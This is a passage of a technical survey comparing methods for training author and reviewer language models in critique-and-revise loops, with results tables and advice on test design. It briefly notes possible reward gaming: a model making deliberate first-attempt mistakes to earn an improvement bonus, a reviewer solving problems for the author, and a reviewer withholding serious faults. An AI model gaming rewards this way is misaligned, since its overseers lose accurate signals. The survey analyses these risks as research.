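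Reinforcement learning on the second answer's correctness had the same problem. A model can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and repeating it, so it never has to learn to revise.

SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this. The first rewards only the second answer and applies a strong KL penalty that keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model can then raise its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total before KL penalties is:

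R = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The researchers recommend setting α above 1. With α = 2, the total reward over both attempts is 2 for two correct answers, 3 for a wrong answer followed by a correct one, 0 for two wrong answers and −1 for a correct answer followed by a wrong one. This would favour making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it. Nothing in the results suggests that the model learned to do this on mathematics, where its first answers became more accurate.

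Cases where the model changed a correct draft to a wrong answer fell from 15.8% of all problems to 1.4%, or from 30% of correct drafts to 2%. The share of wrong drafts that it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Removing either part of the method reduced the gain from first to second answer, which was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

### Training authors to resist, accept or do both

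An author with an outside reviewer also has to respond to the reviewer's arguments. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built training data from debates between two small models about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, for example to accept or to resist the other model's argument, and each reply started its own branch of the debate. A reply earned one point if its answer was correct and another for each correct answer later in its branch.

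The researchers then paired replies that gave different answers to the same message, and used DPO to favour the reply with more points. Some pairs rewarded resisting a wrong argument and others rewarded accepting a right one. They trained one version of each model on only the first kind of pair, one on only the second, and one on an equal mixture. They call training on the mixture persuasion-balanced training.

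In half of the test cases, the author began with a correct answer and its partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the author began with a wrong answer and its partner argued for the correct one. An author that always kept its answer would average 50%, and so would one that always adopted its partner's. The last column gives the reviewer precision above which critiques would help the author, calculated from the capitulation and repair rates in this test.

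| Author | Training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% | 55% |
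| Llama-3.1-8B | Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22% |

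Training only for resistance helped the two smaller models keep correct answers, but they rejected so many valid arguments that they needed a more precise reviewer than before. The largest model didn't keep more correct answers, probably because it refused to answer questions after some training runs. Balanced training improved the average in all three models. It made both Llama models better at handling each kind of argument, which couldn't have happened if the training had only made them more or less willing to change their answers.

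These corrections were easier than most repairs in a review loop because the partner supplied the right answer and the author only had to recognise it. A critic of a proof or a program may correctly identify a mistake but leave the author with most of the work of fixing it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired Llama-3.1-70B with the untrained 8B model in debates. Both models first answered alone, and then the one that had answered first replied to the other. When the larger model went first, the 8B model often persuaded it to abandon its answer. Balanced training of the larger model raised the team's average accuracy over both orders from 71.7% to about 74%. An accept-only model remained sensitive to the order. The resist-only model was less accurate than the 8B model and lowered the team's accuracy.

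Balanced training also helped with questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning, but only when the larger model went first. In that order, the team scored 73.2% with untrained models and 78.5% after training. When the smaller model went first, the score changed little, from 78.5% to 77.7%.

### Later methods and each kind of feedback

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a method meant to improve the reasoning that leads an author to keep or change its answer. SMART searches through many chains of reasoning and explores more branches where the model is uncertain. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the final result and each step that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. The researchers trained the model to resist false claims and unjustified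 challenges, and also tested it on valid corrections.

In each pair below, the first figure is accuracy when the user's question contains a false claim, and the second is the share of valid corrections the model accepts. The original models' accuracy on questions without false claims was 48.9%, 48.4% and 56.7%.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 4.2% / 75.2% | 9.3% / 60.9% | 7.5% / 73.3% |
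| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 20.1% / 35.2% | 23.8% / 27.4% | 21.6% / 46.7% |
| GRPO | 28.0% / 47.8% | 31.4% / 35.9% | 37.0% / 50.2% |
| SMART | 48.4% / 72.1% | 42.6% / 64.8% | 50.3% / 79.6% |

Fine-tuning made the models more resistant, but they accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections. SMART increased resistance much more, and the models still accepted most of the valid corrections. Every valid correction named the right answer, so this test, like the one with debates, gives little evidence about how models respond to critiques that only point out a fault.

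*ReCrit* trains the author on a mix of correct and wrong drafts, with feedback that supports, questions or opposes the draft whether or not the draft is right. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a correct one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The feedback consists of fixed phrases with no scientific content, so the author has to find any mistake by itself.

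The table shows averages over three scientific benchmarks for Qwen3.5-9B. Each row adds one component to the row above. The paper reports spoiled and repaired answers as shares of all questions. I converted them to show spoiled answers as a share of correct drafts and repaired answers as a share of wrong drafts.

| Training | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
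| None | 5.9% | 5.1% | 45.4% |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 8.3% | 7.1% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.3% | 13.9% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted reward values | 4.7% | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the second answer | 3.6% | 15.2% | 53.0% |
| Separate model that settles the final answer | 9.8% | 25.4% | 55.6% |

Rewarding the author for a correct final answer made it revise more drafts, both correct and incorrect, with no net benefit. The four-outcome reward nearly doubled its corrections of wrong drafts, and the next two changes to the training halved the share of correct drafts that it made wrong.

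The last component is a second model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. With it, the system repaired many more drafts but spoiled a larger share of correct ones than the untrained author had. The repairs outweigh the losses when fewer than half of the drafts are correct, as they were here. If the rates stayed the same, the system would do better without the second model once more than about 62% of drafts were correct.

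*ReCrit* also compares its method with *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which adds revisions based on written critiques to ordinary reinforcement learning. An author trained with *Critique-GRPO* corrected a wrong answer on 5.1% of all questions and spoiled a right one on 2.8%, compared with 2.8% and 2.7% for the untrained author. The four-outcome reward increased corrections by much more.

### Stubbornness

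An author can become resistant by ignoring all critiques, which lowers uptake and therefore the repair rate. The resist-only models and the fine-tuned models that rejected most valid corrections both failed this way. Many tests of sycophancy don't detect this failure because they count only the correct answers that a model abandons.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has expressed a preference for a wrong option. Its tests measure how often the model picks the user's suggested answer and how accurate it is when there is no suggestion. A model that had learned to ignore every suggestion, right or wrong, could do well on both. It is reasonable to train a model not to change its answer because of a user's unsupported preference, but a critique may contain information that should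 change the answer.

Authors may also judge critiques better when they have more room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that models correct after a challenge and the correct answers they abandon. The balance between the two depended on how much a model could write before answering again. When a model could write enough, even a challenge with no content could prompt useful self-correction. So a test that demands a short reply may make an author look more compliant, or less able to correct itself, than it would be in a real review loop.

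An author model has to learn to check a critique's claims, and prompting it to write out more reasoning isn't enough. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, a prompt to reason step by step lowered accuracy after an unjustified challenge from 12.4% to 8.1% for Llama 2 and from 18.3% to 11.9% for Mistral. They attribute the drop to the models using the extra steps to rationalise the user's claim. Training with SMART raised accuracy to 51.6% for Llama 2 and 50.2% for Mistral.

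### Surface cues

An author may also learn to respond to features of a critique that have little to do with its truth. The crudest is simply that a critique was given. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models trained to turn critiques into corrections may follow wrong critiques too. Training on only valid critiques gives the author no reason to check them, while training on only false ones can teach it to dismiss them all.

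An equal mixture removes this shortcut, but it also teaches the author to expect half of all objections to be valid. In the worked case from the first section, 43% of objections were valid, so this expectation would do little harm. With drafts at 95% accuracy, only 14% would be valid, and the author would concede too often. Developers therefore need to update the mixture as drafts improve, or tell the author how reliable its reviewer is.

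Tone is a subtler cue. If confident critiques are usually valid in training, an author may learn to trust confidence. Confident false objections will then easily mislead it. The mixed feedback in *ReCrit* is meant to prevent this.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether tone affected Llama-3.1-8B after balanced training. They used several measurements, including how confident each side sounded, to predict when the model would change its answer. Sounding confident made no significant difference. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 96% of its decisions.

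That is a better basis than tone, but it is limited to what the model already rates as plausible. The author model may reject a valid objection if it rates the correct answer as unlikely, and it still won't correct a misconception it shares with the reviewer.

The exact wording of a challenge may also matter. Beigi and colleagues replaced their standard challenge, a question about whether the model was sure, with a tentative statement that its answer was incorrect. SMART's accuracy on Llama 2 fell from 51.6% to 38.9%, and GRPO's fell from 36.6% to 16.7%. The new wording could explain part of the drop by being more persuasive in general, but they don't report the untrained model's score with it, so we can't tell. Still, the drop is large enough that developers should test an author on objections phrased differently from those in its training.

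### The case for training authors

The main advantage of training the author is that it can protect against bad feedback from any source, including mistaken users, faulty tools and other companies' reviewers, which training one reviewer does not address. Some support comes from balanced training on trivia debates, which cut Llama-3.1-70B's rate of adopting misinformation from 60.8% to 22.7% in a separate set of tests. The training also removed the model's 33-point loss of accuracy after the question "Are you sure?"

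However, a developer can't assume that training a model on one kind of bad feedback will fully protect it against others. When Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 only on unjustified challenges and tested it on questions containing false claims, it scored 35.2%, compared with 48.4% after training on both kinds and 6.8% with no training. When they trained it only on false claims and tested it on unjustified challenges, it scored 31.6%, compared with 51.6% after training on both and 12.4% with no training. Training on only the other kind thus produced about two thirds of the full gain in the first test and about half in the second.

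These experiments also used claims and arguments in conversation, not the output of tools. A failed test or a database entry is usually more reliable than another model's opinion, and an author that treated them alike could reject its best evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also warn that resistance could make a model harder for users to control. A user may want a change because of a preference, and an author shouldn't resist that instruction as if it were a factual error.

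The evidence is mixed on whether learning to revise also improves first drafts, which would leave fewer of them in need of review. On mathematics, SCoRe's first answers improved from 52.6% to 60.0%. But ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt raised them to 61.8%, so the improvement doesn't depend on practice at revision, and a developer who mainly wants better drafts can train for them directly. On programming, SCoRe's first answers became slightly worse (52.4% against 53.7%), even though its second answers improved by 8 points. *ReCrit* changed first-draft scores by little more than a point on the 9-billion-parameter model, and balanced training hardly changed them on Llama-3.1-70B.

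## Direct comparisons of author training and reviewer training

Studies of author training and studies of reviewer training usually differ in their models, problems and measures, so comparing their results can't show which role is better to train. In three experiments, researchers trained both roles under fairly similar conditions. Each time, the best trained author and the best trained reviewer scored within 3 percentage points of each other. None of these experiments reports how often a false objection led the system to abandon a correct answer.

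### A trained reviewer against two trained authors

Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL, their two-stage method for training reviewers, with two ways of training the author. All the systems used Qwen2.5-7B and the MATH benchmark.

| System | Role trained | Final accuracy | Discrimination accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author alone | – | 45.74% | – |
| Direct reinforcement learning | Author | 49.78% | – |
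| SCoRe | Author | 56.52% | 72.51% |
| Fine-tuned reviewer | Reviewer | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| Critique-RL | Reviewer | 58.40% | 85.20% |

Direct reinforcement learning rewards the author for correct answers without any review, while SCoRe trains the author to revise its own answers. The best reviewer beat the best author by 1.88 points, but the choice of training method mattered much more than the choice of role. SCoRe beat direct reinforcement learning by 6.7 points, and Critique-RL beat ordinary fine-tuning of the reviewer by 6.6. Comparing only SCoRe with the fine-tuned reviewer would have favored training authors.

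The lead over SCoRe is also about as large as its margin of error. The scores fit the standard MATH test of 5,000 problems. If the two systems had answered separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be:

√[(0.584 × 0.416 + 0.5652 × 0.4348) / 5,000] = 0.0099

The standard error of the difference is 0.99 points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.06 to 3.82 points. Both systems presumably answered the same problems, so a paired analysis, which uses only the problems that exactly one system got right, would probably be more precise. The paper doesn't report how many such problems there were, but if there were 1,000, the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.1 points.

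Neither interval accounts for differences between training runs or for the choice of the best result from each run. When Xi and colleagues repeated both stages of Critique-RL on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter reviewer, accuracy on MATH rose from 48.6% to 51.0%. That gain is larger than Critique-RL's lead over SCoRe, so a modest difference in training budgets could reverse the ranking. Xi and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the others.

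Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the author in Critique-RL on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions, then kept it fixed while they trained the reviewer. The winning system therefore pairs a trained reviewer with an author already trained to use critiques, and an author without that training might have gained less. But this author had no reinforcement learning, so it was probably weaker than SCoRe's at solving and revising. The comparison doesn't include the SCoRe author with a reviewer trained for it, which would have been the obvious next step.

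The systems also use different amounts of computation per problem. Critique-RL generates one draft, one critique and one revision, while direct reinforcement learning produces one answer. Xi and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap by letting the directly trained author answer several times and taking the most common answer. Its accuracy was 52.4% with three answers and 56.8% with twelve, still below Critique-RL's 58.4%. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the lead over direct reinforcement learning, but Xi and colleagues didn't run the same check on SCoRe.

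Discrimination accuracy isn't strictly comparable either, because the SCoRe author judged its own drafts and the Critique-RL reviewer judged a different author's drafts. Nobody gave any of these systems deliberately false critiques, so the comparison can't show whether the SCoRe author would keep a correct answer when another model argued against it.

### Training each role alone and both together

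*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a trained author with an untrained reviewer, and a trained reviewer with an untrained author. It used three small models and five question sets covering reading comprehension, general knowledge, science and reasoning. The author answered and the reviewer commented, over five rounds.

To create training data, the researchers had each model write an ordinary response, one steered towards the correct answer and one steered towards a wrong answer. They simulated a further round of discussion several times to estimate how often each response led to a correct answer. If steering changed that rate enough, they used the ordinary and steered responses as a training pair for DPO. They trained the reviewer first, then trained the author to work with it.

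The table shows accuracy averaged over the five sets of questions.

| System | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate among untrained models | 75.1% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Trained author, untrained reviewer | 78.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.1% |
| Untrained author, trained reviewer | 76.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Both trained | 79.1% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
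| Both trained, two rounds of training | 79.4% | 78.5% | 72.7% | 76.9% |

The trained author did slightly better than the trained reviewer on average, but only because of its 4.3-point lead on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On the other four datasets together, the two averages were within a tenth of a point of each other. Estornell and colleagues found that their trained system was already more accurate on BoolQ in its first answers, before the reviewer responded, so much of the author's advantage there may have come from better drafts.

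The tests also favoured the trained reviewer, which was paired with the same original author it had learned to help. The trained author had learned to work with a trained reviewer but was tested with an untrained one.

The gains from training the author and training the reviewer overlapped. Training the reviewer improved on the untrained debate by 2.3 points, but added only 0.5 points when the author was already trained. The 2.3-point figure is less reliable because the baseline was a debate among copies of the model rather than an untrained author with an untrained reviewer.

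Estornell and colleagues observed that the untrained reviewers were too agreeable and that training made them more willing to disagree. In one example, the author wrongly answered that non-residents can't bring a handgun into New York. The untrained reviewer called this mostly correct, while the trained one pointed out that the passage allows them to carry a gun while passing through the state. But every published example starts from a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't measure whether the trained reviewers also object more often to correct drafts.

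A newer paper, *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a full comparison. It trains Qwen3-4B to answer questions that require several facts from a set of 20 passages. The reviewer reads the author's work in progress and suggests what to do next, rather than judging a finished draft. The author can ask for advice up to three times, and the reward for the advice depends on whether the author eventually succeeds.

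| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither, no reviewer | 21.56% |
| Reviewer only | 46.88% |
| Author only, no reviewer | 49.69% |
| Both | 63.56% |

Training only the author gave a score 2.8 points higher than training only the reviewer, but the test had only 200 questions, each attempted eight times. The reviewer-only score has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the author-only score is about as uncertain, the standard error of the difference is up to 3.8 points, so either kind of training could be better.

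The value of training both the author and the reviewer is much clearer. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the author until it stopped improving, then trained a new reviewer to advise it, which raised success by another 13.9 points. More author training of the same kind probably wouldn't have achieved this. The gain was smaller than the 25.3 points a reviewer had added to the untrained author, mainly because fewer failures remained. Reviewing eliminated 32% of the untrained author's failures and 28% of the trained author's.

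These results may not carry over to a loop where the reviewer criticises finished answers. An author that chooses when to ask for advice is less exposed to unwanted objections, and the study doesn't measure how often bad advice ruined a promising attempt. Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on self-contained problems, such as mathematics, this kind of training can teach the reviewer to solve the problem itself and have the author copy its solution. The reviewers on MATH could have done the same, in which case part of their gain came from adding a second trained solver.

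### Using a trained reviewer with other authors

One practical argument for training reviewers is that one reviewer can serve many authors. Xi and colleagues tested this by pairing their Qwen2.5-7B reviewer with two other authors: a model ten times its size and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They ran the tests on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and on TheoremQA, whose questions require theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance.

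| Author | Test | Author alone | Fine-tuned reviewer | Critique-RL reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 79.14% | +0.06 | +1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | TheoremQA | 21.38% | +0.25 | +2.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 84.60% | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | TheoremQA | 21.63% | +8.13 | +8.75 |

The gains on MATH-500 are 6 and 10 problems out of 500, too few to rule out chance. On TheoremQA, Critique-RL gained 8.75 points, compared with 8.13 for the reviewer trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The scores are consistent with a test of 800 questions, so the difference is only five correct answers.

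Most of that 8-point gain may have come from the author's second attempt rather than the reviewer's criticism. The fine-tuned reviewer gave the right verdict on 24.4% of the reasoning model's TheoremQA drafts, while approving every draft would have given the right verdict on 21.6%. Unless many verdicts were unreadable, or the reviewer objected to correct drafts more readily than to wrong ones, it must have objected to fewer than 5% of all drafts. Repairing every wrong draft it flagged would then have raised accuracy by less than 4 points. The rest of the gain must have come from drafts that the reviewer approved and the author changed anyway. A second attempt may have helped the reasoning model finish its solution or state its answer in a readable form.

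Trained reviewers produce larger gains on longer tasks. The reviewer that Polezhaev and colleagues trained with Qwen3-4B also helped three larger authors, raising their success by 9 to 13 points when the passages were supplied and by 1 to 6 points when the authors had to search Wikipedia. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a trained reviewer raised six coding agents' solve rates on programming tasks by 5.6 to 16.0 points.

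Transfer can also fail. On DeepDive, a set of questions that require web search, the reviewer that Polezhaev and colleagues trained on supplied passages lowered one author's success from 48.8% to 44.5%. A version trained on Wikipedia searches raised it from 48.8% to 49.8%. Their larger author tended to keep searching after it had found enough evidence, so it benefited most from advice to stop and answer. The smaller one tended to stop too soon and benefited from advice to search further. A reviewer that has learned one author's weaknesses may therefore give another author the wrong advice.

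### A fair test

A fair comparison needs four versions of the same loop: neither role trained, only the author trained, only the reviewer trained, and both trained. All four should start from the same models, with the same fine-tuning, if any, to teach the author to follow critiques. The version in which only the author is trained should still include the untrained reviewer. Otherwise the test would compare training the author with adding a reviewer.

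Training only the author and training only the reviewer should be compared at equal training compute rather than equal numbers of steps, because a step can take more compute for one role than the other. Training the reviewer by comparing eight critiques of one draft requires generating eight critiques and eight revisions, while training the author by comparing eight responses to one critique requires one critique and eight revisions. Training both roles should be tested at two budgets. Splitting a single role's budget between them shows how best to allocate a fixed amount of compute, and giving each role a full budget shows how close the combined gain comes to the sum of the separate gains.

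The versions should also use equal computation when they answer, with the same number of calls to each model and similar limits on output length. One control should use the same computation to generate independent drafts and select the most common answer. Another should include a revision but no useful critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, revising with no critique raised the average score on a 100-point writing benchmark by 0.97 points, and revising with a critique of some other text raised it by 0.55. The trained reviewer's own critiques raised it by 2.78, so revising without a critique achieved about a third of that gain. For problems with a known answer, researchers should also score any answer the reviewer proposes, to find out whether the reviewer has become a second solver.

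Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether training improved the drafts or the review. In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a solver, a verifier and a corrector together, and the full system's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 85.6% to 93.3%. The accuracy of the solver's drafts rose from 86.5% to 91.1%, so better drafts account for 4.6 of the 7.7 points. The other 3.1 came from review, which lowered accuracy by 0.9 points before training and raised it by 2.2 afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how much the verifier and the corrector each contributed.

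To test the roles separately, researchers can give every reviewer the same stored drafts, some correct and some wrong, and measure the false-objection rate (f) and the detection rate (d). They can then give every author the same drafts with the same critiques, some valid and some false, and measure the capitulation rate (k) and the repair rate (r). Researchers still need to run the full loop, because k and r also depend on the reviewer.

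Deliberately supplying false critiques also lets researchers measure k much more precisely. In the worked case from the first section, 1,000 problems produce only 160 false objections, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points for a k of 50%. If the researchers attach a false critique to each of the 800 correct drafts, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. These critiques should come from several reviewers and vary in tone, so the author model can't recognize them by surface cues.

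A comparison should also pair each trained author with new reviewers, including some much less precise than its training partner, and each trained reviewer with new authors. Researchers can also pair models saved at different points in training. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) did this for a system that generates web pages. Later reviewers helped every version of the author, and later authors did better with every version of the reviewer. The score rose from 38.4 for an early pair to 41.5 for the latest. But the authors and reviewers had trained together, so the result doesn't show how well either would work with a new partner.

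### How large the test must be

Suppose the true accuracies of two versions are 58% and 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with different problems for each version, the number of problems needed per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.02² ≈ 9,500

This is nearly twice the size of the MATH test. Giving both versions the same problems reduces the number needed, because problems that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. How much it falls depends on how often exactly one version is right.

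| Comparison | Problems per version |
|---|---|
| 2-point difference, separate problems | 9,500 |
| Same problems, exactly one version right on 30% | 5,900 |
| Same problems, exactly one version right on 20% | 3,900 |
| Same problems, exactly one version right on 10% | 2,000 |
| 2-point overlap between the gains, separate problems | 19,000 |

The last row is about whether training one role reduces the benefit of training the other. Testing this requires comparing the gain from training the reviewer when the author is trained with the gain when the author is untrained. That comparison uses four uncertain scores instead of two, so it needs twice as many problems.

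More test problems can't compensate for too few training runs. Suppose final accuracy varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 1.4 points, even with an unlimited test set. With five runs per version, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, small enough to detect a 2-point difference.

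## Training author and reviewer as two separate models

Polezhaev and colleagues trained a new reviewer for an author they had already trained, and they treated that author as finished. If the author then learns from the new reviewer, the author changes and the reviewer becomes out of date. Joint training is meant to prevent this.

### Why a fixed reviewer goes stale

An author model's mistakes change as it trains. A reviewer that has learned to spot calculation slips becomes less useful once the author stops making them, and it may never have been trained to find the deeper mistakes that remain.

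Training also changes how the author responds to feedback, which changes when an objection is worth raising. In the worked case from the first section, an objection raises accuracy only if the draft is more than 56% likely to be wrong. If training lowers the author's capitulation rate from 50% to 20% and raises its repair rate from 40% to 60%, that threshold falls to 25%. A reviewer that learned when to object from the old author's responses will now approve many drafts that it should challenge.

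In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much one reviewer helped two versions of the same author. They tested critique-guided improvement (CGI), a method for agents that act step by step, in an online shop, a text-based science laboratory and a text version of Minecraft. At each step the author proposes five actions, the reviewer criticises each one and suggests a revision, and the author chooses what to do. Both models started as Llama-3-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the reviewer on critiques by a stronger model that could see an expert's solution, then kept the reviewer fixed.

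| Author | Average score alone | With the trained reviewer | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.7 | 61.4 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned on expert solutions | 51.7 | 62.2 | 22% |

The last column is based on the shortfall from a perfect score of 100, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the reviewer's smaller effect on the better author. On the shopping tasks, the reviewer even lowered that author's score slightly, from 76.1 to 74.7. The new reviewer that Polezhaev and colleagues trained for their improved author did much better by this measure, eliminating 28% of that author's failures, compared with 32% for the original author. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but their results contrast as one would expect if reviewers go stale.

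Yang and colleagues attributed the problem to the author, which had become worse at using critiques, so they retrained it instead of the reviewer. In each of three rounds, the author worked with the fixed reviewer, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. They then fine-tuned the original model on those attempts, on the critiques paired with the actions that followed, and on general instructions. The average score rose to 74.2. It was 68.5 after the first round, or 50.4 without the pairs of critiques and actions, so practice at using critiques mattered a great deal. Almost two thirds of the gain over the fine-tuned author came from the science tasks. That result needs some caution because, according to the paper, 350 of the training tasks came from that benchmark's test set, and they may overlap with the 200 tasks used for evaluation.

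### Training in alternation

CGI adapts the author to a reviewer that never changes. An alternating scheme adapts both, one at a time:

1. Freeze the author. It writes a draft for each problem, the reviewer writes several critiques of the draft, and the author revises the draft once for each critique.
2. Score the critiques and update the reviewer to make the better ones more probable.
3. Freeze the updated reviewer. Collect new drafts, critiques and revisions from the two models.
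4. Update the author, using the revisions that succeeded or improved on the draft. Return to the first step with the new author.

Freezing one model while the other trains keeps the frozen model's behavior stable. The drawback is the computation needed to generate new text for each round. Old critiques and revisions reflect how an author behaved before its last update, and the scheme is meant to avoid training on that outdated behavior.

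### Who deserves the credit

The second step needs a score for each critique, but the revision also depends on the author, which can improve a draft despite a useless critique or fail to improve it despite a correct one. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, whose system WebLoop generates interactive web pages, documents several ways in which the quality of a revision can differ from the quality of the critique. WebLoop's reviewer reads the page's code without running it, and a browser then tests the revised page.

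| Page | Critique | What the author did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing chat messages | False objection to a working feature | Made a harmless change | Feature still works |
| Tabs for search results | Right that a feature fails, wrong about the cause | Followed the advice | Feature still fails |
| Editing items in bulk | Names one of two faults | Followed the advice | Feature still fails |
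| Audit timeline | Right, with the correct fix | Followed it in one revision, ignored it in another | One success, one failure |
| Trending topics | Right about a missing feature | Confused two variables while adding it | A working counter breaks |

An outcome reward depends only on the last column, so it would not penalize the false objection on the first page, and it would give the same good advice on the audit timeline two different scores.

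Scoring each critique on several revisions makes its score depend less on chance. Suppose one critique leads to a successful revision 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. With one revision per critique, the better critique scores higher in 42% of cases, the worse one scores higher in 12%, and the rest are ties. With three revisions per critique, the better one scores higher in 65% of cases, and the worse one still scores higher in 12%. WebLoop averages over three revisions for this reason. CGI uses a cruder method that keeps every critique from a successful attempt, so a useless remark early in a long task gets the same credit as the advice that made the attempt succeed.

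But averaging can't show why a critique failed. If this author nearly always fails at a certain kind of repair, a correct request for it will get a low average score. Whether the reviewer deserves that score depends on its purpose. A reviewer meant only to help this author should perhaps ask for something else, but one that also warns human readers should report the fault anyway.

### Larger reviewers and larger authors

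*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026, argues that a critique's usefulness is limited by the author's ability to act on it. The researchers first ran a controlled test on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments. They enlarged the reviewer while keeping the draft and the author fixed, then enlarged the author while keeping the draft and the critique fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, acting as judge, rated the critiques and how closely the revisions followed them. The benchmark's evaluator scored the writing.

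The table shows the comparisons in which both roles grew by the same amount, on ten-point scales.

| Change | Quality of critique | How closely the author followed it | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, Qwen3 8B → 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Author, Qwen3 8B → 32B | fixed | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Reviewer, Llama 8B → 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Author, Llama 8B → 70B | fixed | +1.09 | +0.32 |

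Larger reviewers wrote better critiques, but the authors did not follow them more closely. Enlarging the author brought two to three times as much improvement as enlarging the reviewer, which fits the tests described earlier, where the refiner's size mattered more than the reviewer's.

In one example, the 8-billion-parameter reviewer recommended local changes to a martial-arts story, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the author made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter reviewer proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the author adopted only scattered pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for the smaller reviewer's critique. The researchers chose this case and three others because they showed the pattern,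 and they warn against concluding that smaller reviewers are better.

The contrast is also less stark than it looks. A larger author could have improved a smaller model's draft without any critique, and the test didn't control for this. The reviewer's effect isn't negligible either. An improvement of 0.09 on a ten-point scale is 0.9 on WritingBench's usual 100-point scale, which is larger than some of the differences between training methods in the main experiment.

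### A reward for the whole exchange

The researchers' reward, TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), comes from a judge that reads the assignment, the draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge first rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and possible to act on
- whether the revision follows it
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed
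- whether both stay faithful to the assignment

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The four ratings are there to make the judge assess each question first, and no formula combines them into the overall score.

This deals with half of the credit problem, because the judge is instructed to give a low score when the revision improves for reasons unrelated to the critique. But by design, a valid critique also scores poorly if the author fails to carry it out. The reviewer therefore learns to request changes that the current author can make. As the author improves, more ambitious requests start to score well, which is the argument for updating the reviewer again. The risk is that a reviewer trained for a weak author learns not to report serious faults that this author can't fix, and so detects fewer of the errors that matter.

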